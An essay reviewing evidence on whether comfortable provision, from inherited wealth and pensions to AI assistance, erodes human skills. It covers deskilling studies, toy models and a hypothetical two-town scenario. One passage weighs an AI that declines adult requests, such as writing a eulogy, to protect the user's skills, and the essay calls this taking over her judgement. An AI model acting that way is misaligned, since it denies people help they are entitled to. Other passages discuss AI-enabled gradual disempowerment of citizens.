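Some of what people learn evidently survives even when they cannot recall it. Sonja Hofer and colleagues found in 2009 that nerve cells in mice grew new connections when the animals adjusted to having one eye closed. Many of the connections remained after the eye reopened, and the mice adjusted faster when it was closed again. A person who has done a job before also knows what a good result looks like and which mistakes to expect.

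Some knowledge lasts for decades. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them fifty years earlier. They had lost much of their Spanish in the first three to six years, but hardly any more over about the next 25 years.

People who never learned a skill have none of these advantages. The Beijing families sent to farm at Lalin, for example, had little to relearn, because their ancestors had left the land a century earlier.

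### Teachers on a waiting list

Economists disagree about whether people lose skills while they are unemployed. Michael Dinerstein, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Constantine Yannelis studied Greek teachers, who often wait years after qualifying for the state to give them a post. How long they wait depends largely on where vacancies arise, so those who wait longest are not necessarily the worst teachers. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (2022), they found that each extra year without a formal job lowered the test scores of a teacher's pupils by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 48th. They estimated that teachers lost 4.3 per cent of their skill a year.

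Jonathan Cohen, Andrew Johnston and Attila Lindner tested for decay directly in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (2023). They used German surveys that measured the same people's skills both in and out of work, and found no sign that general skills declined during unemployment.

Both results could be right, because an unemployed person still reads letters and adds up bills, while a teacher without a class cannot practise keeping thirty teenagers quiet. The Greek teachers may also have been out of date with the syllabus rather than worse at teaching. However, Per-Anders Edin and Magnus Gustavsson (2008) did find a decline in a general skill. Among Swedish adults tested in both 1994 and 1998, a full year out of work was associated with a drop of about five percentile places in the ability to understand and use printed information. But people whose reading was already getting worse, perhaps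 through illness, may have been more likely to lose their jobs.

### Retirement and memory

Retired people are closer to effortless provision than the unemployed, since many have a secure income and chose to stop work. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Interviewers read out ten words and asked people to repeat as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later. People remembered fewer words in countries where pension rules encouraged early retirement, and Rohwedder and Willis concluded that retiring early had damaged their memories. They suggested that expecting to retire early might also harm people who were still working, because a man of fifty who plans to stop at sixty has less reason to learn anything new.

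Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello replied in 2013 that countries with later pension ages also tended to have better-educated old people, who do better on cognitive tests. Allowing for schooling removed a large part of the estimated effect of retirement. Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) studied Americans whose employers had offered them special terms to retire early, which avoided comparisons between countries. They found no clear harm to the memory and reasoning of office workers, and retired manual workers did, if anything, slightly better.

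Plamen Nikolov and his co-workers studied a pension that China introduced in rural areas from 2009, a few counties at a time. They estimate that it lowered older people's scores on memory tests by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The basic pension was only 55 yuan a month (about $8), which would hardly allow a farmer to stop working. The researchers think the main cause was that recipients socialized and volunteered less. But Lingguo Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a different survey and found that the same pension improved older people's cognitive function.

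### Marienthal

The classic study of lost initiative is *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), named after an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile mill, shut down during 1929 and 1930. *Marienthal* describes the village when most of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging. The park became overgrown, although hundreds of people had time to look after it. About two-thirds of the men the researchers watched walking down the main street stopped at least twice, while the women, who still had houses to run, seldom did.

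Poverty explains much of this. The researchers divided families by their state of mind, from "unbroken" to apathetic, and found that morale was lower where income was lower. The unbroken families had 34 schillings a month per adult, the resigned ones 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic ones 19. The relief rules also punished the initiative that the men seemed to lack, because officials could stop a man's relief if they caught him doing casual work for pay.

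The villagers of Marienthal had wanted to keep their jobs, unlike an heir who quits a job to pursue an interest. A recent experiment suggests that many unemployed people there still want to work. From 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that those who took part were better off, had more social contact and felt their days had more structure. Marienthal therefore shows that people can lose initiative within two or three years of losing their jobs, but it is poor evidence that comfort would have the same effect.

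### Doctors who worked with AI

AI help removes the practice without making anyone poor. The best-known evidence that it can make experts worse comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

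The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but their study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the fall may just reflect a heavier workload. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

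These doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget something so familiar. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully because they had got used to the machine pointing things out. If so, their performance should recover once they stop using it.

A Norwegian trial tested whether using AI makes doctors less skilled. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they had it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per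 cent afterwards. Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. When the researchers measured them, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

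*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. It includes the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial. The effect on doctors who train with AI from the start is also unclear. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later did better on their own than those taught without it, but the study had only six doctors. A system that points out polyps may teach beginners what they look like, and beginners still have to steer the camera and remove the polyps themselves.

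### Pupils and programmers who asked for answers

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned access to it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the hinting version solved 127 per cent more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In a later test without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group.

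The hints largely prevented this harm. Pupils with the hinting chatbot solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who had used only textbooks, but did about as well in the test. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils with the ordinary chatbot had used it as a "crutch". Those who did worst had learned less of the new material, but none of the pupils had necessarily forgotten anything.

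Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster on average, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz afterwards. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them.

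Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write all their code, gradually came to rely on it or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged less than 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more. But only two to seven programmers followed each pattern of use, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

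In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and clearer instructions only reduced this to about 25 per cent. This is weak evidence that people may not go on practising once they no longer need to, since the participants were working for pay and had no particular reason to want to learn the library.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to measuring initiative. In the largest of their three experiments, 585 American adults worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After eleven problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, against 77 per cent for the others. They also skipped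 10 per cent instead of 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 per cent of the questions and the others 1 per cent, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, but the AI group had had less practice, and some may have been annoyed to lose the AI's help. Pay did not depend on the answers, so people lost no money by skipping a question. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last until the next day. They suggest that people who have just seen a machine solve a problem in seconds find it more tiresome to do the next one themselves. If so, using AI could make people less willing to start tasks even while their skills remain intact.

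Newer studies mostly agree, but many are small or did not assign AI at random. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that, among 55 students, those with AI scored 89 per cent on their coding tasks and the rest scored 69 per cent. Immediately afterwards, only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85 per cent of the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

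*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. It links a style of practice typical of AI use to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite competitions. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The study cannot show who actually used AI, a common difficulty. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the datasets that record how millions of people use AI do not measure what they learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

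People's impressions of their own abilities cannot replace tests of them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Some felt that their abilities were wasting away, but the researchers did not test whether this was true.

### A model of irreversible loss

A person who forgets a skill can usually find a teacher. Whether a whole society could recover one depends on whether learning requires people who already have the skill. A simple model illustrates this, using invented numbers. Let C be the society's competence in some skill, from 0 (nobody has it) to 1 (full competence), and let p be the share of the relevant tasks that people still do themselves. Competence then changes at the rate

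dC/dt = apC(1 − C) − d(1 − p)C.

The first term is learning. It increases with practice (p) and with the number of people who can teach (C), and slows as less remains to be learned (1 − C). The second term is loss, which increases as people hand over more of the tasks. The constants a and d set the speed of learning and of loss. Competence settles where the two terms are equal, at

C = 1 − d(1 − p) ÷ (ap).

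If a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and people do a fifth of the tasks themselves (p = 0.2), competence is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2. If p is below d ÷ (a + d), which is 1/6 here, loss always exceeds learning and competence falls towards zero.

Now suppose that people can learn the skill without a teacher, for example from books or by trial and error. Learning no longer depends on C, so the first term becomes ap(1 − C), and competence settles at

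C = ap ÷ (ap + d(1 − p)),

which is above zero as long as people do any of the tasks at all.

| Share of tasks people still do | Competence if learning needs teachers | Competence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.36 |

The two versions hardly differ while people do half the tasks, so a society at that point could not easily tell from its competence which version described it. Which version fits better probably varies from skill to skill. A patient person can learn long division from a textbook, but glassblowing is very hard to learn without watching someone do it. Even in the harsher version, competence approaches zero but never reaches it, so people could always recover the skill by practising again, whereas a real skill like glassblowing can be lost when the last person who knows it dies.

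*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses almost the same equation as the harsher version. It adds a small amount of learning that does not need existing skill, and a second equation in which people delegate more as AI becomes better than they are. Park, Kim and Han conclude that human competence collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert ability, and that the loss is practically irreversible.

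The irreversibility follows from one of the model's three axioms, that learning requires existing capability, although Park and colleagues write that it emerges from the mathematics. Dropping that axiom, as in the right-hand column of the table, removes the trap. The 85 per cent threshold comes from simulations in which random fluctuations push people into dependence, and they describe it as hypothetical and not yet observed. They also calculate that having people do a fifth of tasks without AI would leave competence 92 per cent higher than otherwise. The model assumes that practice creates skill, so some benefit is guaranteed, and its size depends on the numbers they chose.

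Those numbers come partly from the studies described above. For education, Park and colleagues take the 17 per cent gap between the Turkish pupils after four sessions and calculate a forgetting rate of

−ln(1 − 0.17) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.047 per session.

But the Turkish pupils had failed to learn something new, so their results are weak evidence of how fast people forget. In both this model and the simpler one, the speed of learning depends only on what people know now, so neither allows for the faster relearning that Ebbinghaus measured. Both therefore underestimate how quickly people can regain an old skill, though not necessarily how quickly their children can learn it.

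The estimate of recovery time is also doubtful. Park and colleagues say that a society starting from nothing, with all AI removed, would need about 2,000 units of time to regain half its competence, and that ten years of delegation could take centuries to undo. Solving their equation with the same numbers gives about 92 units. Learning starts very slowly but speeds up once a few people know enough to teach the others.

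## Which lessons apply to people served by capable, benevolent AI

If people delegate to AI for long enough, nobody might be left who knows enough to teach the others, or the AI might do the teaching. Aristocrats, bannermen and the citizens of oil states were never in either position, so their history is a guide only where their situation closely resembles that of people served by AI. Many writers have compared such groups with people in an automated future, but mostly to answer other questions.

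### Keynes and the idle rich

John Maynard Keynes drew the best-known comparison in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. They would then have to learn to live without struggling for a living, an adjustment he dreaded. He called the rich of his day an "advance guard" because they already lived this way, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" at it.

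Keynes's verdict covered only rich people with "no associations or duties or ties", so it would not apply to a landowner who sat as a magistrate and drained his tenants' fields. Keynes was also thinking about contentment more than ability. He described well-off wives who no longer needed to cook, clean and mend, did not enjoy these jobs enough to do them for fun, and could find nothing they enjoyed more, but such women might still have cooked very well. His only evidence was his own impression of the rich. He expected ordinary people to do better, partly because they would choose to do more for themselves.

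Keynes also thought a fifteen-hour week might be enough work for most people. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that the average working week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40. Most people in those countries still need a wage, so nobody has yet tested Keynes's fear on a whole population.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort has no practical use. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. He would meet it with a "leisure culture" that educates people for hobbies, the arts, sport and conversation, and for which he finds historical precedents. In his more extreme future even studying is pointless, because machines can edit knowledge directly into people's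 brains. Enfeeblement would hardly matter there as long as the machines worked, since anyone could regain a lost skill without study.

Bostrom's main concern is whether such lives would have meaning. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, illustrates one of the answers in Bostrom's book with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and is probably quite happy. Alexander does not discuss whether the man could run his own house.

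Collier uses Saint-Simon's Versailles and Ostrander's society women to warn about status. She thinks people can live meaningful lives without jobs, but that a job lets them earn respect for what they do instead of who they are. She cites interviews with ordinary American workers, most of whom were greatly relieved to return to their workplaces after the Covid lockdowns. They liked having company, but most of all they liked feeling competent and respected. This is a reason to expect some people to keep up a skill without pay, as long as somebody still respects them for it.

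### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people because people bring them taxes and profits, or could threaten their power. They worry that a government living on taxes from AI companies would gain little from good schools, much like one living on oil. They suggest watching where public revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

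*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and others, makes a similar argument and extends it to soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they may refuse an order or let a rebellion succeed. A government with automated police would not face this risk.

Both arguments are about bargaining power. A shipyard welder loses hers once a robot can weld for less, even though she welds as well as before. People who could do very little for themselves might still be powerful if their votes counted.

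Benevolent AI does not guarantee that people will be provided for, because it may be benevolent only towards whoever gives it instructions. An AI that faithfully serves a finance minister could help him close schools. Kulveit and his co-authors say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. If governments and firms did abandon people, those people would face hardship rather than lose competence through effortless provision.

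The two worries do overlap in what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, so competence falls before AI has made anyone's life more comfortable. For example, a hospital that expects machines to read all its scans in five years may stop training radiologists now.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The average Saudi public salary is about $3,100 a month, on top of free schooling and healthcare. Many foreign workers in the two countries are poor, but they are not citizens.

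*The Intelligence Curse* itself contains evidence against the error. It quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but they put its infant mortality at 263 in 1971 and still at 109 in 2010.

The error matters because Omanis cannot be evidence both that rulers neglect people they do not need and that generous provision spoils people. Gulf rulers provided for citizens whose taxes they did not need, largely because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government that could use advanced AI to detect plots early and put down an uprising with drones. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is about what rulers would do, so it does not help us judge whether Omanis have become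 less able.

### Where AI is a riskier provider

Even if AI does provide for people and keeps doing so, this provision would differ in several ways from a stipend or a staff of servants.

AI can supply judgement as well as goods. An aristocrat's servants cooked and carried for him, but he usually decided for himself whom to trust and when to sell woodland. Lao She's family lived on a palace guard's stipend and had to decide which debts to pay first. Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* argues that people would stop making such decisions even if AI acted in humanity's best interests. If the AI's choices reliably turn out better, someone who insists on choosing for herself ends up with a worse job or marriage. Krook compares this to placing the whole human race under conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who cannot.

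Losing judgement would be worse than losing the ability to cook, because people need judgement to notice what else they have lost and to tell whether the AI is still serving them well. But the rich have long hired stewards and lawyers to exercise judgement for them, and Ottoman sultans left much of the government to their grand viziers. In many personal decisions, nobody can say which outcome is better without knowing what the person wants, and she may find that out only by choosing. An AI might correctly forecast that her life would be quiet in one town and frantic in another, but be unable to tell her which to prefer.

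These points weaken Krook's argument but do not refute it. A steward was expensive and looked after only the estate, whereas AI advice could cost almost nothing and cover every decision. Someone who asks it about everything gets no practice even in the decisions that only she can make.

Earlier elites also had skilled people beneath them. Bertrand Russell pointed out that landowners could be idle only because others were industrious, and that the landowners never wanted others to follow their example. The planters' sons in the American South and the Beijing families at Shuangcheng lived off land that other people knew how to farm. If machines do the farming, there may be no people who know how.

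The machines could preserve the knowledge and teach it to anyone who asked, but only while they worked. When a duke's cook died, the cook next door could train another. If an AI both cooks and holds the recipes, a single failure leaves people without meals and without a way to learn to make them. Printed manuals would help, and so would hobbyists. Many people already bake bread or keep bees for pleasure, but they are less likely to take up essential work such as running a sewage works as a hobby.

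Another difference is that the reward for skill may fall for everyone at once. If thousands of plumbers won the lottery and retired, wages for plumbing would rise and attract trainees. If AI did the plumbing, wages wouldn't rise in this way, because nobody would notice a shortage of plumbers.

People keep practising some skills that machines have mastered. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Keynes thought that people want some things only to rise above their neighbours, and that such wants may have no limit. If he was right, people will go on competing when they no longer need wages, some of them at difficult things.

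Alexander is less sure. He imagines a computer that predicts from people's genes and training exactly how much they can lift, and doubts that weightlifting would remain interesting. But people still play chess even though machines can instantly detect their mistakes. A more serious problem is that admiration preserves only the skills people admire. Veblen's gentlemen learned Latin but could not cook. A society that admired chess might preserve concentration and the habit of learning, which would be valuable in a crisis, but still have nobody who could repair a water main.

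### Where AI is a safer provider

AI can teach the people it provides for, whereas oil revenue cannot and a duke's cook had no particular reason to. It could patiently tutor every child, giving hints instead of answers, as one of the chatbots in the Turkish school experiment did.

Leisured people rarely lacked teachers. The Wanggiya clan made good use of its tutors, but most bannermen did not keep up the Manchu language despite the court's schools and bonuses. AI tutors would help people who want to learn and have no teacher more than people who see no reason to learn.

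AI provision also need not forbid or penalise effort, although the Qing dynasty and the relief officials in Marienthal did. If provision is unconditional, someone who grows her own potatoes does not lose any support. Much of the idleness in the historical record came from such bans and penalties, so there is no reason to expect all of it to recur.

A kind provider might, however, reintroduce a ban for safety. Suppose a machine surgeon harms one patient in 100 and a supervised trainee harms three. A hospital that cared about its patients would stop training surgeons, and fear of lawsuits would make it stop sooner. Krook expects society to resist human decision-making in general once machines make the important choices. Simulators could preserve part of the skill, and trainees could do operations where mistakes are easy to fix. But as the machines improve, letting beginners operate on anyone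 becomes harder to justify.

Finally, AI may be more reliable than earlier providers. Nauru's phosphate ran out, and the Qing dynasty cut stipends long before it fell. Drago and Laine say that nobody can run out of AI as they can run out of oil. They do not find this reassuring, because the prospect of running out gives oil states a long-term reason to develop other industries, and a government with a permanent source of wealth would lack that reason.

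Reliability can even increase the total harm if people respond to it by forgetting how to cope. Suppose that a poor supply system fails once in 100 years and that each failure kills 1,000 people, because most of them know what to do. A better system fails once in 1,000 years, but by then hardly anyone knows what to do and each failure kills 20,000. The average number of deaths a year is

1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 with the poor system, and

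20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 with the better one.

With different numbers the better system would come out ahead, and in either case it provides centuries of good service. Reliability is an advantage of AI provision, but the size of that advantage depends on what people can still do when the AI fails. AI systems may also fail together, as households of servants never did, because thousands of copies of one system can have the same fault.

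### If the provision never failed

So far, this section has described competence as insurance against a breakdown in provision. If the provision were permanent, the insurance would be worthless, and some people would conclude that losing competence does no harm. Nobody could know in advance that the provision was permanent, but it is still worth asking what would be wrong with losing competence if it were.

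People also need competence to govern themselves. In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville described a government that looks after its citizens too well, "an immense and tutelary power" that foresees their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns. Unlike a parent, it tries to keep them children rather than prepare them for adulthood. The citizens elect it and console themselves that they at least chose their guardian.

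Tocqueville thought elections would not be enough to keep such people capable. They would choose a ruler only once every few years but submit in small matters every day, so they would get far more practice at submitting. He was therefore inclined to think freedom more necessary in small things than in great ones. He argued that people who had lost the habit of running their own affairs would eventually choose bad rulers.

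He was making a prediction, and he said his contemporaries would remember nothing like it. Later welfare states do not support his prediction very well. Norway's government provides a great deal and Norwegians still elect competent governments, though most Norwegians also have jobs in which they make decisions all day. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have not lost interest in politics either.

Even so, he identifies a problem that permanent provision would not solve. People with a perfectly reliable supply of food may still have no idea whether to build a new town, how to bring up children or what to ask the AI for next. Alexander suggests that politics would remain a real activity even in Bostrom's utopia, because people would still disagree about such things. To take part, they would have to understand an argument, weigh advice and change their minds, but they would not need practical skills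 such as welding. People could therefore lose a great deal of competence without becoming worse at governing themselves.

Some people also value competence as part of a good life. Krook holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, and compares people who let an AI run their lives to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders claimed to own. The comparison is weak because slaveholders used force and the slaves could not leave, whereas someone who lets an AI plan her week can go back to planning it herself. It becomes stronger if she has delegated for so long that she is no longer able to.

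Philosophers disagree about whether a life needs achievement. Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which people in Bostrom's utopia could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review of the book, adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which would make its loss easier to bear. But appreciation often takes skill. Someone who has tried to play the cello usually hears more in a quartet than someone who has not, so a person who aims only to appreciate things well may still have reason to practise.

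No study of heirs or bannermen could settle this dispute, because it is about what makes a life good. People who believe that contentment is all that matters have no reason to object to permanent provision that keeps people content, while those who think that making and mending things is part of living well would see a loss even if the provision never failed.

### Catering and caring

A benevolent AI might try to prevent these losses, but only if its makers had a suitable idea of benevolence. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) traces how engineers have tried to get machines to do what people want. At first they wrote the goal as a score to maximise. Later they built systems that watched people and inferred their goals. More recently they have asked people to choose repeatedly between two results. A simulated robot learned a backflip from a few hundred such choices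 in about an hour, and the makers of ChatGPT used the same method.

These methods make machines do more of what people ask for or choose, which may not be good for those people. Christian points out that a system which infers goals from behaviour would enable a compulsive gambler. He thinks real care includes helping people to look after one another and to stop needing care. The machine in Forster's story and the automated house in Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950) both fail this standard. When the father in "The Veldt" wants to switch the house off for a while, his son asks whether he would have to tie his own shoes. The boy also resents losing a picture-painting machine, which his father removed so that he would learn to paint.

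Rousse describes the danger in Christian's account as AI "spoiling us", and wants designers to move from catering to caring. One of Rousse's tests is whether a system helps people put their concerns into words or does it for them. For example, if a man asked for a eulogy to give at his father's funeral, an AI that catered to him would write one in seconds, while a caring one might ask what his father was like when he lost at cards and leave the writing to him.

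A man who asks an AI for a eulogy may simply want the eulogy. Parents can refuse a child's request because the child will grow up and probably thank them. Christian considers whether a machine could appeal in the same way to a person's future self, to their higher purposes or to some objective idea of their good. Refusing an adult's request on any of these grounds could turn the machine into Tocqueville's guardian. If an assistant decided which tasks an adult should do for herself, it would be taking over her judgement in order to protect her skills.

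It would be safer to let people decide for themselves when AI should not help. Someone learning Italian can tell her assistant in advance not to translate menus, and can cancel the instruction whenever she likes. Alexander reports a bolder idea from *Deep Utopia*, which is to have zones where machines never help, so that climbing a mountain there is really dangerous. He asks what should happen when a climber who agreed to this lies dying in a crevasse and begs for rescue. Refusing every rescue seems cruel, but if rescue always comes, the danger is not real. Most of the practice people need is more like reading a menu, which does not raise this problem.

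Not all care should aim at independence, and Christian accepts that care for the dying cannot. A paralysed man may be able to run a business because a machine types, lifts and drives for him. Delegating those tasks gives him more chance to use his other abilities, and it would be perverse to limit the help for fear of spoiling him.

### Two towns after sixty years

The people least inclined to practise are also the least likely to ask an assistant to let them do a task themselves, so leaving the choice to individuals may not preserve enough skill. A community could arrange for practice instead.

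Two hypothetical towns, Fenwick and Oakley, each have 20,000 people, and the two populations start out alike. The same AI supplies both with food, water, medicine and advice. People in Fenwick do as they please, while every adult in Oakley spends two weeks a year growing food, running the waterworks or nursing, with the AI switched off. Every summer, teams from Oakley's streets compete to repair a pump or bring in a field of barley by hand. Each essential trade in Oakley also has masters, who keep the title only while they are training an apprentice.

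For sixty years the two towns look much the same in official statistics. Nobody in either town needs a wage, and although the bread in Oakley is sometimes burnt, people are equally healthy. An inspector could discover the difference in what people can do only by switching off the AI and giving them tasks.

Then, after sixty years, the AI fails for good. Almost everyone in Fenwick who had a job before it came is now at least eighty, so nearly everyone is a beginner. If it had failed after ten years, thousands of former farmers, plumbers and nurses could have relearned their work fairly quickly.

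Suppose that each town needs 2,000 growers to feed itself, and that a grower can train four beginners in a year, so that the number of growers multiplies by five. Oakley has 400 people who can grow food on a large scale, and Fenwick has ten keen gardeners who could manage it. At the end of each year the numbers are:

Oakley: 400 → 2,000

Fenwick: 10 → 50 → 250 → 1,250 → 6,250

Oakley has enough growers after one year and Fenwick after four. If each town has two years' food in store, Oakley survives and Fenwick probably starves. With five years' food, Fenwick would survive too, so stored food can make up for some lost competence. Help from Oakley could also make up for it. If Oakley lent Fenwick 100 growers, both towns would have enough growers after two years. A world of towns like Fenwick might therefore be reasonably safe if it had a few towns like Oakley that were willing to share.

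The numbers are invented, and skill is only part of what the towns would need. Growers who have seed and hand tools can start at once, but those who have practised only with the AI's machinery may be helpless when it stops. People also have to organise themselves. Oakley's street teams know one another and are used to deciding who does what, whereas in Fenwick somebody would have to call the first meeting. Oakley's advantage is plausible but not certain, because Boston's West Enders also knew their neighbours very well and still failed to organise against demolition.

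It is also uncertain whether Oakley's customs would last sixty years. People might come to practise them too rarely for them to be useful, as the banner troops did with mounted archery. If Oakley's AI quietly corrected mistakes during the duty weeks, people would learn little. Young people who disliked the duties could move to Fenwick, as energetic Kentuckians once crossed the river to Ohio. Since the duties would not be necessary, Oakley would have to make them enjoyable or admired.

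Two weeks a year for sixty years is about 2.3 years of each person's life. If the AI never failed, that time would have been wasted for someone who valued competence only as insurance, but not for someone who had enjoyed the barley harvest or learned to run a meeting there.

### How far each lesson carries over

The table lists the main findings about people who lived on earlier kinds of provision and how far each applies to people served by capable, benevolent AI.

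| Lesson | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with more unearned money do somewhat less paid work. | In part | The direction is probably the same, but the estimates come mostly from modest sums in societies where other people worked and jobs were available. |
| People who never learn a skill are worse off than people who stop using it. | Applies | This depends on how people learn, whoever provides for them. It matters most for children born after the AI arrives. |
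| Leisured people practise what their peers admire. | Applies | People can compete for respect without needing wages, as chess players do. The skills they admire may not be useful ones. |
| An elite can safely forget practical skills because other people have them. | Does not apply | Machines may replace the skilled people as well, unless a society deliberately keeps some in practice. |
| Bans and penalties on work can make capable people look helpless. | In part | AI provision need not include either, but safety rules could stop beginners from practising. |
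| Heirs tend to run firms less well than outsiders. | Does not apply | Families choose from very few candidates, which would reduce performance even if wealth did the heirs no harm. |
| Comfort ruins a ruling group in about four generations. | Does not apply | The evidence is mixed even for dynasties, and Ibn Khaldun's explanation also depends on murdered rivals, rising taxes and outside attackers. |
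| Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes can neglect them. | In part | AI could free rulers from needing people, but this concerns power. Gulf rulers provided generously for their citizens. |
| Groups that lose their provision, or get new opportunities, can adapt within a generation or two. | In part | Samurai, slaveholders' sons and Saudi women joined economies that other people were already running. After an AI failure there might be no such economy. |
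| Children can learn less when benefits replace a parent's job. | In part | The Dutch children may have gained from seeing a parent work, or from fearing that benefits would end. Neither need happen where nobody has a job and provision is secure. |
| Help that supplies answers can reduce learning, and hints can largely prevent this. | Applies | The experiments used AI itself, though they lasted only a short time and tested narrow skills. |
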